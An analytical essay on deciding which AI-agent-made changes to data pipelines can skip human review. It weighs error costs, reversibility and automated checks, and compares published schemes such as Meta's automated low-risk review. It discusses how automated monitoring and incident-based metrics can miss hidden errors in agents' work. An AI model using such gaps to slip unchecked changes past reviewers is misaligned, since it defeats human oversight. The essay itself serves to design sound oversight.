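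The cost of an error is the hardest input to estimate, because a few errors can account for most of the total. Suppose 99 out of 100 undetected errors cost $500 each and the other costs $2 million, perhaps because the company has to correct its published accounts. The typical error costs far less than the $4,500 threshold, but the average error costs about $20,500, so a $50 review prevents about $225 of losses on average.

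A company could easily draw the opposite conclusion from its own records. If the shop's agent passes 50 changes a week, about 57 wrong ones reach production in a year, and there is about a 56% chance that none of them is the $2 million kind. In such a year, the errors cost about $28,000 in total. Reviewing every change would have cost $130,000 and prevented half of that loss. Skipping review therefore looks like a clear success until a $2 million error occurs, which happens on average once every 21 months. A clean audit does little to rule out such errors, because they affect only about one passed change in 4,500.

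If the expensive errors all come from a recognisable tenth of the changes, such as those that feed the accounts, reviewing only that tenth would cost $13,000 a year and prevent more than $500,000 of losses on average. Sorting changes by risk can therefore save more than improving the review of every change.

### A sorting rule

Four properties of a change affect that calculation. Fewer wrong changes pass when an oracle exists. An error does less damage when the company can reverse the change, when few others depend on the table, and when the error would surface soon.

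The company could skip review if a change has an oracle, can be reversed, affects a table that few others depend on, and would cause errors that people would notice. A person should approve any change that lacks an oracle or can't be reversed. For the remaining changes, where many others depend on the table or errors would stay hidden, the company could run an extra comparison before the merge and audit more of them afterwards.

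Adding the properties into one score would be a mistake. Wang and Qi argue that a strong check can't justify an irreversible change, because any mistake would be permanent, and that easy rollback can't make up for a weak check. Approval doesn't make an action reversible. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether the company can undo an action depends on the action itself.

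| Change | Does an oracle exist? | Can the company reverse it? | Do few others depend on it? | Would errors surface soon? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a column | Yes, the contents should stay the same | Yes | A search can show this | Usually, because old queries stop | Skip review if the search finds no outside users |
| Migrate a table that has legacy output | Yes, the old table | Yes, while the old system runs | Often not | Yes, in the comparison | Skip line-by-line review; a person decides on any differences |
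| Change the definition of revenue | No | The table, but not published accounts | No | No | The accountants approve it |
| Repair a failed pipeline automatically | Only for some faults | Usually, on a branch | It varies | Often not, because the alarm has stopped | Rerun freely; review changes to code or data |

The column rename is safe only if the search covers everyone who uses the table. The search would probably miss a colleague's spreadsheet that reads the old column once a quarter. Keeping the old name as an alias for a few months would prevent that spreadsheet from breaking.

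Whether an automatic repair needs review depends on what it does. Restarting a job after a network failure needs no review if the job is idempotent. Filling in missing prices or picking a new date column involves a decision about what the data means, so it needs review, as the new revenue definition does.

Keles, Menon and colleagues at the monitoring company Datadog apply a similar principle. *Closing the verification loop* proposes delegating whatever a company can verify automatically and keeping people involved in the rest. The engineers had agents build replacements for two widely used data systems, Redis and Kafka, and relied mainly on automated tests instead of reading every line of code. The tests injected crashes and disk failures, and in one case exposed a bug that lost data only when the disk failed at a particular moment. The results are encouraging, but both replacements ran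 in a staging environment, and the behaviour of Redis and Kafka is much better defined than what a shop counts as revenue. Keles and colleagues say production measurements should reveal mistakes in the tests themselves. Such measurements would show that a system is slow or crashing, but not that a revenue total is wrong.

### Published schemes and their evidence

Meta has the best-documented scheme for sorting changes by risk. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe how it decides whether an AI-generated change can go live without human review:

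1. It excludes some code outright, including code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.
2. It checks the source of the change. A set of agent instructions for one type of task must have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and must have a low rate of reverted changes.
3. A machine-learning model predicts the risk. Depending on the source, only the safest 20% or 50% of changes normally continue.
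4. A language model reads the code and must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that it is safe.
5. The change goes live after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

The scheme has reviewed more than 535,000 changes, including some that people wrote, and released about 331,000. Meta reverted the reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and they caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But the scheme selects low-risk changes, so these rates would be lower even if its automated review caught nothing. The rates also include the 38% of reviewed changes that the scheme did not release. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not randomised. The paper also reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change, which is impossible as written.

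Other schemes have less evidence behind them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) would let an agent earn autonomy separately for each type of action, but would always require human approval for irreversible actions that affect many systems. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes five levels of autonomy and ratings for factors such as reversibility and the effect on customers. It counts human approval only if the log shows that the approvals were substantive.

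| Scheme | Sorts by | Always leaves to people | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | Source, track record, predicted risk, a model's review | Financial-reporting code, among other exclusions | Production results, without random assignment |
| Wang and Qi | A saved old version and a check of measured strength | Changes that fail either condition | Experiments on parts of the rule |
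| *Builder, Defender, Breaker* | Severity, reversibility, urgency, an independent oracle, exposure to attack | Changes to requirements | No experiment |
| *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* | Track record for each type of action | Irreversible actions with wide effects | Calls the existing evidence thin |
| *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* | Level of autonomy and six risk factors | Depends on the level | A proposal |

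Wang and Qi tested some of their assumptions on a simulated airline's customer-service agent. Restoring a saved copy of the agent's instructions brought back its original behaviour, but asking a model to write edits to reverse the changes did not. Before they were rolled back, the changes had altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation, and no rollback could repair those outcomes. Changes selected using weaker checks tended to be worse, but with only 20 test tasks the difference could have been due to chance.

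The schemes agree most on reversibility, but only Meta's gives much weight to what kind of code is changing. None of them appears to have been tested on data pipelines. Meta's results would be a poor guide there because they depend on reverts and incident reports, which happen only after someone notices a problem. A wrong revenue table that nobody noticed would count as a success, and a risk model that learned from past incidents would have few examples of such errors. A better test would send a random sample of the changes that qualify for automatic release to a human reviewer and release the rest, then independently recompute the affected tables in both groups and compare how many are wrong.
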